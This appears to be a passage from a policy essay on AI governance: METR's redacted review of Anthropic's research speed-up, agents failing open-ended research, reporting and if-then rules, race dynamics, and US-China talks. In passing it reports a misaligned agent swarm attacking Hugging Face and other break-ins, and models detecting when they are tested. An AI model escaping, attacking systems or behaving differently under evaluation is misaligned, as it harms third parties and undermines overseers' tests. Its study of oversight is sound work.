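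Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it, but not what it was. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

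Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled the matter either. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on tests of public models, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

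The reactions fit the arithmetic of the example. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks self-improvement at this speed would probably kill everyone, had expected the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he reports making only minor changes to his forecasts and says the people who changed their minds were those who had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped METR investigate OpenAI's agents, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz also reads the assessment as showing no clear bottleneck ahead, but he admits that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part a doubter would most want to see.

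### Whether agents can do open-ended research

METR's estimate covers tasks where success is easy to define and check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research where success is harder to define and check. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were not public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for computing. One author from each original paper then graded the agent's work like a conference submission.

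Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including reviewing the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, but they lacked judgment. They began with promising ideas but gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research.

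The study was informative partly because some of the results surprised the people who ran it. Before the experiment, twelve of the co-authors made predictions, and their median estimate gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. That estimate was, if anything, slightly too hopeful about the science. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which did not happen.

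Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question themselves. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way, so the choice of model was probably not the main cause. But the co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment, or became locked into their first conclusions.

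The AI reviewers rejected the agents' drafts nearly every time, which could support either side. If the reviewers can recognise bad research, developers could use them to train agents to do better, and progress might be quick. But both papers were bad, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers were discerning or just harsh.

METR's finding and this one are compatible. A doubter can conclude from them that AI speeds up the routine parts of research and will soon be held back by the parts that need judgment. A believer can reply that Anthropic apparently doubled its pace without agents that have such judgment, so perhaps such agents are not needed. Who is right depends on how much progress at frontier developers requires open-ended research and how much comes from raising scores on well-defined tasks. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. The best evidence is in the developers' own records,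 so both sides have a reason to ask for disclosure as well as testing.

### Preparing to regulate

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) distinguishes between transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, and reporting requirements, which make them give it to a government agency. Reporting requirements can cover trade secrets. An agency with secure systems and enough expertise could have read what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment without passing it on to competitors. The burden on companies could also be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under Joe Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

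Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Their programme includes reporting rules, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing and much better pay for technical staff. They think early rules often become outdated. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that the personal computer soon made largely obsolete. But they think recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will start too late.

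In a web preview of the essay, Winter and Bullock argue that optimists and pessimists may disagree about how to use this capacity but "should agree on building it". But they assume a real possibility that within about ten years AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and someone who rejects that has less reason to prepare.

Winter and Bullock use "radical" to mean that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" on keeping their options open, because even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost. That goes too far for many doubters. In the worked example, even a perfect test is worth no more than $36 billion to someone whose estimate is 2%, and real tests are worth less. A capable testing agency would cost very little compared with these sums, so the case for one doesn't depend on unlimited spending.

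Egan, Michaels and Withers, who were concerned mainly with national security, proposed a similar plan in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security. They asked the US government to build the ability to notice emerging risks, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. They wrote for an administration that had promised not to burden the industry, and they argued that preparation protects innovation. An AI disaster could hold back AI, just as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades. Someone who doubts that AI will ever threaten humanity can accept that reasoning, particularly if they want the technology to succeed.

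### Rules that take effect when tests find something

A test is useful only if somebody acts on the result, and one way to make sure of that is to write the action into law beforehand. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then rules of this kind, which take effect only when a stated condition is met. For instance, a rule might require stronger security if testers find that a model can carry out a cyberattack on its own.

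The two sides can agree on a rule of this kind while disagreeing about whether it will ever take effect. Suppose the $200 billion regime in the example starts only if a perfect test finds danger. The doubter, who sees a 2% chance of that, expects the rule to cost $4 billion, compared with an expected loss of $40 billion from doing nothing. The believer expects it to cost $120 billion, compared with $200 billion for an immediate regime. The expected savings are $36 billion for the doubter and $80 billion for the believer, the same as the value of the test to each.

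Egan and colleagues apply the idea to testing itself. Companies had so far shared information with the government voluntarily, but Egan and colleagues expected this to become harder as companies had more to lose from disclosure. They wanted officials to prepare a plan for compulsory information-sharing and testing in case the voluntary arrangements failed. A skeptic who trusts the companies should expect the plan to go unused.

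Deciding whether the condition has been met is harder, as Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy shows. In an August 2026 risk report, the company judged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the company was less definite in the private version, where it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

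In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that after reading the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had also passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

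This is a problem even if Anthropic acted in good faith, because the company wrote the threshold, held the evidence and judged whether it had crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey had too few participants and badly framed questions. An if-then law would need an outside body with access to the developer's records to take the measurement. It would also have to specify what happens when the result is ambiguous, since a figure of 1.97 with wide error bars will not satisfy people whose money or safety depends on a threshold of two.

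Some opponents of regulation object to giving an agency experts and legal powers at all, because it may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this seriously and answer that elected politicians must keep control. They also left wider emergency powers out of their proposals, because a government could use those to punish companies it dislikes. Reading reports and testing models give officials much less power to abuse, though a badly drafted reporting rule could still be a burden.

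### Defences that work whatever the tests show

Some measures are worth taking before any test results arrive. Suppose backup systems for hospitals and water utilities cost $10 billion and save $12 billion by limiting power failures and ordinary crime. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 0% had no use for the testing body but would still find the backups worth building. If the ordinary savings were only $9 billion, that person would refuse. The doubter who puts the danger at 2% would still accept if the backups also cut a $2 trillion AI loss by 5%, because that adds $2 billion in expected savings and brings the total to $11 billion.

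Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favor resilience, meaning protection that still works when a model is badly aligned or in the wrong hands. Much of what Egan and colleagues recommend for incidents would also help in those cases. For example, they want government and industry to rehearse emergencies together and review what went wrong after each incident.

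Those who believe the extreme forecasts see a limit to resilience, since no society recovers from extinction. They may still support it because it makes smaller disasters less likely to grow. The two sides disagree about whether it can replace non-proliferation, the effort to limit who obtains powerful models.

### When gathering evidence becomes an excuse for delay

A company that dislikes a rule can always delay it by asking for another study. The worked example leaves out this problem because the test result arrives before the government has to decide. Suppose the test takes two years and the regime cannot begin until the test is finished. The doubter loses nothing, because they planned to wait anyway. The believer should wait only if a dangerous AI would have less than about a 7% chance of doing its damage in those two years. If the chance is higher, the believer should impose the regime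 at once and test afterwards.

So the objection is strong for anyone who thinks that AI is probably dangerous and that the danger is close. Secrecy makes it stronger because, as Brinsa observes, when AI helps to build its successor, oversight may only be able to make a difference between an internal advance and its disclosure.

Egan and colleagues call a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks, because effective protection takes time to develop. Winter and Bullock likewise want governments to build their capacity while the evidence is still coming in, so that they can act on a clear result without first spending years on hiring and drafting. They urge people who favour stricter rules to support these measures anyway and to keep campaigning for more.

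That answers the objection only if the evidence eventually leads to a decision. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate once the need is clear, but people who disagree about AI will also disagree about when that is. A law can reduce this disagreement by specifying which finding would trigger a stricter rule and setting a date for the test. It can also apply the stricter rule to any developer that withholds the evidence. Otherwise, a developer that expects an unwelcome result gains by keeping its records closed. Believers have another reason for caution, because legislators who have just passed a reporting law may feel that they have dealt with AI for the next few years.

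## Why doubters want rules that bind competing companies and countries

AI companies could test their models and report accidents without a law, and some do. Anthropic and OpenAI both let METR investigate them. Doubters who still want binding rules have two main reasons: a developer bears only part of the harm it causes, and one that takes time over safety can fall behind a competitor that doesn't. The same two problems arise between countries.

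### Who pays for the damage

An externality is a cost that one party imposes on others without paying for it. Suppose a developer could isolate its test machines properly for $20 million. If it doesn't, its agents will cause an expected $100 million of damage, $90 million to other organisations and $10 million to the developer. The developer would therefore have to spend $20 million to save itself an expected $10 million, even though isolation would save everyone together $100 million.

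Lawsuits could close that gap. If the victims recovered every dollar, the developer would bear the full $100 million and would pay for isolation. But victims may not know whom to sue, or even that anything happened. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed the break-in. If victims recover only a tenth of their losses, the developer expects to pay $9 million in damages on top of its own $10 million loss, and the $19 million total is still $1 million less than the cost of isolation.

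Victims also cannot recover more than a company owns. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company that would go bankrupt at $50 billion has no financial reason to treat a $500 billion disaster as worse than a $50 billion one. Someone who finds Amodei's timetable far-fetched can make the same point about a smaller company and a smaller disaster.

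AI can cause harm through its data centres as well as its software. In a panel discussion that Hendrix (2026) transcribed in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations described a data centre in Memphis that was harming nearby residents. Existing permit rules could have protected them, but in Duffy's account the rush to support AI overrode those rules. Michael Lind, who thinks existing laws are nearly sufficient, could take this as a reason to enforce them. The case also suggests that haste can weaken a rule after a legislature has passed it.

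### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies can each develop AI either carefully, with longer tests and tighter security, or quickly. The numbers below show each company's profit after costs such as lawsuits, repairs and lost customers.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A is fast | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If company B is careful, company A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Going fast is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2. Both would prefer 3, but whichever company slows down first drops to 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Jacob Coxon's description of his former colleagues.

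A rule that makes both companies careful raises each from 2 to 3, so even a selfish company could welcome it if its competitor has to obey it too. These numbers don't depend on any risk of extinction. Two fast companies might do worse than two careful ones simply because break-ins are expensive and customers stop trusting the products.

Going fast always earns 1 more than being careful, so the rule works only if the expected fine for breaking it is more than 1. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine itself has to be more than 4.

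A sceptic can object that when two companies agree to release new models more slowly, part of their gain may come at the expense of customers, who have fewer products to choose from. Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals for this reason, and Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and would need government support. Yann LeCun's complaint about regulatory capture reflects the same suspicion. A public safety standard that any newcomer can meet is less open to this objection than a private deal among the leading companies, but a standard that only those companies can afford to meet would be just as bad.

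Companies also compete more than once, which can keep them careful without a law. Suppose each stays careful until the other goes fast, and then goes fast in every later round. A company that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 once, then 2 instead of 3 in every later round. Cheating therefore benefits a company only if it values each round less than half as much as the one before. A doubter who expects gradual progress can hope that companies value later rounds enough to stay careful. A believer may expect the winner of one round to be so far ahead that there is no next round. The threat of retaliation also fails to deter cheating that nobody notices, which is a problem in an industry that does so much in private.

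Careless companies sometimes lose out in the market. "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives self-driving cars as an example. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Waymo, which had moved more cautiously, expanded. But everyone can see which company's car hit somebody, while harm from a social media feed is much harder to trace, as are many computer attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to deploy unsafe AI can happen, and they want governments to deal with them through rules for each sector.

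### When checking is enough

Now suppose that fast development by either company exposes both to a shared disaster. This could be an attack that shuts down the networks they depend on, or an accident that turns the public against AI. The danger is the same whether one company goes fast or both do, and it costs each an expected 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from every outcome in which anyone goes fast produces a different game:

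| | First game | With a shared disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 3 each |
| One fast, one careful | 4 for the fast one, 1 for the careful one | 2.5 for the fast one, −0.5 for the careful one |
| Both fast | 2 each | 0.5 each |

A company that is sure its competitor will be careful now prefers to be careful too, because 3 is better than 2.5. If it expects its competitor to go fast, it still prefers to go fast, because 0.5 is better than −0.5. With these numbers, being careful is the better choice if the company believes the chance that its competitor will be careful is above two-thirds. At 50%, being careful yields 1.25 on average and going fast yields 1.5. If an inspector's visits raise that confidence to 90%, the company prefers to be careful, by 2.65 to 2.3, even without any fines.

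In the first game, the same inspector would achieve nothing, because going fast is worth 1 more no matter how much the companies trust each other. Executives who fear a disaster that would ruin them too may therefore need only verification to slow down, while executives who expect no such disaster will slow down only to avoid a penalty. So a doubter who thinks that companies' recklessness endangers other people but poses little danger to the companies themselves has an especially strong reason to want a binding law.

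### Amodei's account of the race

Amodei's essays describe this problem from inside one of the leading companies. In September 2026 he wrote that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom that made AI's risks worse, and that the industry had to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that by 2026 an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

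His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators with employee-level access would work inside each company to check that it keeps its promises and to report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it could be verified. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did.

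Smith (2026) reports in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, quickly said they agreed. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Altman also slowed OpenAI's development that month and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. If these executives mean what they say, they are closer to the second game than the first, and the evaluators could help a lot. But a company that planned to race would also gain by persuading its competitors to slow down, so an endorsement is weak evidence until somebody can check it.

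Amodei (2026) believes that competition can also reward care. In the first game, a company would be careful without any law if its care earned it more than 1 in better staff and loyal customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then became much more interested in the practices they heard about. He calls this effect very strong, but admits that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

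The second essay, published on 30 November, outlines principles for legislation and announces that Anthropic had begun to follow them on its own. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and decided as an experiment to wait 14 days before using each new model for research on capabilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

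The delay is evidence against the simplest version of the first game, in which no company ever slows down on its own. Anthropic may expect the gain in reputation to outweigh what it loses by delaying, or its leaders may care about things that the game's numbers don't include. But the delay is likely to have little effect on the risk to everyone else. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its decision did not bind other companies. Amodei wants a law partly for that reason, although Anthropic would also benefit from a law that made its competitors do what it already does.

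### Why one country's rules are not enough

Models, attacks and companies all cross borders. An agent running in one country can break into a hospital in another. People in hostile countries can use a model even if its developer obeys every law at home. Anthropic said Iran had used the company's model to target US Navy warships, according to a *Wall Street Journal* headline that Hendrix read to his panel. Developers can also rent computing power abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that new American limits on China's access to advanced chips cover data centres outside China where Chinese organisations rent machines.

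Governments can face the same competitive pressure as companies. A government that demands long safety tests may fear that developers will move to a more lenient country, or that a rival's armed forces will get ahead. If every government reasons this way, they all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

A state can hold competing companies on its territory to the same rules by fining those that break them. No authority can fine the United States or China, so agreements between them rest mostly on each side's expectation that the other will retaliate if it cheats. Each can retaliate only if it can detect cheating, so verification matters even more between countries than between companies.

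The parties to such an agreement need not share a forecast. The analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely out-of-control AI was to cause a catastrophe, but some thought it would threaten both powers. Terrorist attacks using AI could also endanger both. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but their belief in AI's value for global competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

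### Four levels of cooperation

Cooperation between governments on AI falls roughly into four levels, ranging from steps that require little sacrifice to agreements that place real limits on what governments do.

| Level | What governments do | Support among doubters | Support among believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Appoint experts to assess the evidence together | Narayanan and Daron Acemoglu advised the first *International AI Safety Report* | Yoshua Bengio chairs the report; Geoffrey Hinton advised it |
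| Common testing standards | Agree how to test models, so that results from one country are useful in another | Likely among those who want audits at home | Amodei, among companies in democracies first |
| Incident exchange | Warn one another about attacks, accidents and escaped agents | Security companies that signed the August letter on cyberdefence | Anthropic, which signed the same letter |
| Binding limits with inspection | Restrict what anyone may build and let inspectors check | Little; Gary Marcus objected to a ban that bound only the United States | Andrea Miotti wants a ban on superintelligence; Amodei wants limits on pace that outsiders can verify |

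The lower levels of coordination attract more support because a country loses less if the other side cheats. A country that shares its evidence about AI accidents still has that evidence, but if it stops training large models while its rival secretly continues, it may lose something it cannot get back.

Doubters have particular reasons to hesitate at the fourth level. Many fear that limits would concentrate AI in a few companies or governments, and some think the systems the limits would forbid are impossible anyway. Someone who supports audits at home also may not support a common international standard, since they may trust their own government's testers but distrust a committee that includes a rival's.

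### What governments have agreed together

International cooperation has gone furthest in shared science. More than 100 experts led by Bengio produced the second *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared on 3 February 2026. Its advisory panel includes members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes the evidence without recommending particular policies, so people with opposite forecasts can work on it. It finds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a good test result may not predict how a model will behave in use. This finding bears directly on the next level of cooperation.

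In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is to summarise research without prescribing policy, and the dialogue cannot make binding rules. Even so, the United States and one other country voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, while 117 voted in favour. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI.

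In February 2026, more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration of the fourth global AI summit, held in New Delhi. They included China and the United States, although the United States had refused to sign the previous summit's text in Paris. The New Delhi declaration was voluntary and dealt largely with access to AI and its benefits. Leading developers promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages, which is useful but far from a common safety standard. At the same summit, the White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

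The most notable progress on sharing information about AI incidents came from Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who have never endorsed an extreme forecast. Trump received Xi in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Their economic officials had already discussed early warnings of AI threats in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two presidents then agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

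The White House called the US-China dialogue on AI the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said that both sides had agreed to the term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same results, with AI seventh, but calls it the "AI Dialogue". The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

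Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel, or what each side would tell the other. This gap is serious because an agreement that covers only catastrophes would miss cases like the Gemini break-ins, while one that covers every intrusion would require both governments to admit things they would rather keep quiet. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still considered the summit's results important because working groups can help keep a dispute from escalating.

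The talks moved towards testing in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the 10th that the two countries would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he expected them to exchange good practice for evaluating models before release, and that he wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Ordinary software could start such a misunderstanding. If an escaped agent attacked a Chinese power company from an American server, the Chinese government would have to decide quickly whether the US government had sent it.

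Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He described the agreement once as covering any military decision and once as covering major military actions, so it is unclear whether it would apply to a single drone. The new commitment is broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which was that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has described any way to check the new commitment.

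On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he also called AI "almost completely good" and said its "bad elements" needed very careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control and urged countries to adopt it more widely. Trump evidently sees a difference between warning China about accidents and letting an international rule bind American companies. Michelle Ng (2026) writes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that AI and chips remain among the harder disputes between the two countries. Their leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

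No agreement has reached the fourth level. In September 2024, the Council of Europe opened for signature an AI convention that binds the states that ratify it, but the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit how capable a model may be or provide for inspectors in data centres.

### Whether cooperation means losing to China

The most common objection to such rules is that careful countries will lose to China. Trump expressed this view in September when he said, "Whoever wins with AI wins." The concern also appears in the title of a 2026 Brookings podcast with Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* According to ABC News, Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, in the same essay where he proposed a slowdown.

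The objection is strong against a unilateral slowdown, which is why Marcus opposed the Sanders-Casar ban, but weak against one that both sides observe. If American developers are six months ahead and work at half their usual pace for a year while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the whole lead is gone. If both sides halve their pace, the lead stays the same size, and Chinese developers would need a year to cover it instead of six months.

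It hardly applies to the lower levels of cooperation. Telling another government about an escaped agent doesn't slow anyone's research, and companies can do much of their safety testing while other work continues. Bessent made a similar distinction after Shenzhen. He said keeping humans in charge of military operations had nothing to do with competition, but he also insisted that American laboratories keep their technological lead.

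Amodei wants to combine talks with export controls on advanced chips, since a longer lead leaves more time for safety. The Trump administration has done both. It tightened chip restrictions on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and still reached the agreement on military AI. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. If so, the controls provide a good deal of time, but they also give Beijing a reason to suspect that talk of safety is a way to hold China back.

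If superintelligence is close, a lead of a few months might be decisive, so even people who fear the technology have reason to worry about falling behind. Doubters who think AI will spread slowly have less reason to worry. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain more from spreading a general technology through their economies than from inventing it first. On that view, a six-month delay to a model matters little if businesses take decades to reorganise around it. It is hard to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and also claim that a short delay would give China a decisive advantage. A doubter could consistently make an exception for cyberweapons, where even a small lead might be dangerous without superintelligence.

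Smith writes that China must be made "properly scared". This makes sense in the second game above, where fear of a shared disaster makes both players willing to slow down. But the proposal is of little use to doubters, who would have to spread a fear they think is unfounded. They would have more success with dangers that both governments already recognise, such as terrorists with AI-designed weapons or an attack that each side blames on the other.

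The objection remains strongest against binding limits, because cheating would be hard to detect. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre and measure its power use, but the same machines can run a permitted product or a forbidden experiment. A country can also rent computing power abroad, so inspectors would have to look outside its borders. METR spent eleven weeks inside a company that had invited it and still could not say with confidence how fast the company's research was moving. A government that wanted to hide something would give inspectors much less access.

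## Backing one policy for different reasons, and how such alliances fail

The United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI without agreeing what to call them. Similarly, people within one country can vote for the same law while rejecting each other's reasons for it. Legal scholars and philosophers studied such alliances long before debates about AI audits began, and their work helps explain which ones last.

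### Agreeing on a rule without a shared theory

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes how judges who disagree about liberty and equality can decide cases together. They have too many cases and too little time to settle the philosophy first, so they try to agree on who wins and on a narrow reason for it. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Laws to protect endangered species attract support in the same way. One supporter believes that people have duties to nature, another worries about the stability of ecosystems, and a third hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

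Sunstein (1995) wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more particular. In his 1994 lectures, he quoted Stephen Breyer on the commission that wrote the US criminal sentencing guidelines. Its members could not rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, because there were good arguments on opposing sides, so they relied on past practice. This approach also spares people from attacking one another's deepest beliefs when the decision doesn't require it.

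People can also agree on a principle and leave its application open. Almost everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. Legislators have often created regulatory agencies and told them to make "feasible" or "reasonable" rules, leaving officials who took no part in the bargain to decide what those words meant. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) argues that it is crucial for people to agree on abstractions when they write a constitution and on particular practices when they live under it.

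People who agree on a principle may discover only when somebody applies it that they never wanted the same thing. This is less likely when they agree on a specific rule, because they know roughly what they will get.

### Agreements that survive a change of power

The philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, looked for terms on which a whole democratic society could live together for generations. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing religions and philosophies accept the same principles of justice as right, each for reasons from their own outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* compares such principles to a module that fits into many worldviews. Its example is the Second Vatican Council, which based the right to religious freedom on human dignity as people know it through revelation and reason, a right that an atheist can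 defend without appealing to revelation.

Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that suits each side for the moment. Two rival states may keep a treaty only while neither gains by breaking it. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should suppress heresy, so either side would have stopped tolerating the other once it was strong enough. Rawls therefore asks whether a group would still support the terms if it became dominant.

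Sunstein's kind of agreement demands less, because judges don't have to find a rule right by their deepest convictions, or even know what those convictions are. Sunstein says he is interested in people who agree on individual cases despite disagreeing about general principles, while Rawls is more interested in people who share an abstraction but disagree about cases.

### The proposal for AI policy

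Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI. They saw a split between researchers who worried about near-term harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worried about long-term ones, including threats to the survival of societies. They said such an agreement requires an underlying disagreement that is hard to resolve in the time available and an urgent practical problem that both sides share. They believed AI met both conditions but acknowledged that others might disagree.

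They suggested four areas for cooperation: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and opaque systems that steer people's behaviour. On the last, one side fears manipulation by companies and governments today, while the other fears that one generation could use such tools to impose its values on all later ones. Both have reason to want rules that make the people behind these systems accountable.

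Stix and Maas support their case with the history of three other technologies. In 2003, a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the debate about nanotechnology to a caricature, and the field missed a chance to involve politicians in developing it responsibly. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete policy goals and built links with politicians and Soviet scientists. Their work helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

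These cases suggest that experts have more influence when they are united. They are weaker evidence that experts who agree for different reasons gain the same influence, because the biologists at Asilomar largely worried about the same hazards and the opponents of missile defence shared a theory of nuclear deterrence. The treaty also illustrates Rawls's point about truces, since the United States withdrew from it in 2002, when the Soviet Union no longer existed and American leaders wanted missile defences.

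Stix and Maas admit that their proposal has weaknesses. If people never examine their underlying disagreement, they cannot tell which future question will break the alliance. A quick bargain on one policy may also end a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a better policy. The worst result would be agreement on a slogan such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development". Both sides would have no usable rule and would find it harder to discuss their differences openly. To avoid this, Stix and Maas recommend concrete measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

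Such alliances can produce slogans, as the economists' vague letter of July 2026 shows. There is less evidence that agreement ends discussion, since the people who wrote the 2025 joint text also recorded their differences.

### Which kind of agreement AI policy has

| Kind of agreement | What people share | What they leave open | An example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a measure | A specific rule and a narrow reason for it | Their deeper reasons | Developers must tell the victims of a break-in within three days |
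| On a principle | A general aim | What the aim requires in practice | AI should benefit humanity |
| Overlapping consensus | Terms that each side thinks right in themselves | Their wider outlooks | People should keep control of decisions to kill |
| Modus vivendi | Terms that suit both sides for now | What happens when power shifts | Believers accept audits until they can get a ban |

Most of the agreement between doubters and believers falls between the first two rows. "Independent audits" is far more specific than "responsible AI", but it leaves open who audits and what happens after a bad result. Sunstein also describes this middle case, in which people accept a mid-level principle but disagree about both the theory behind it and particular cases.

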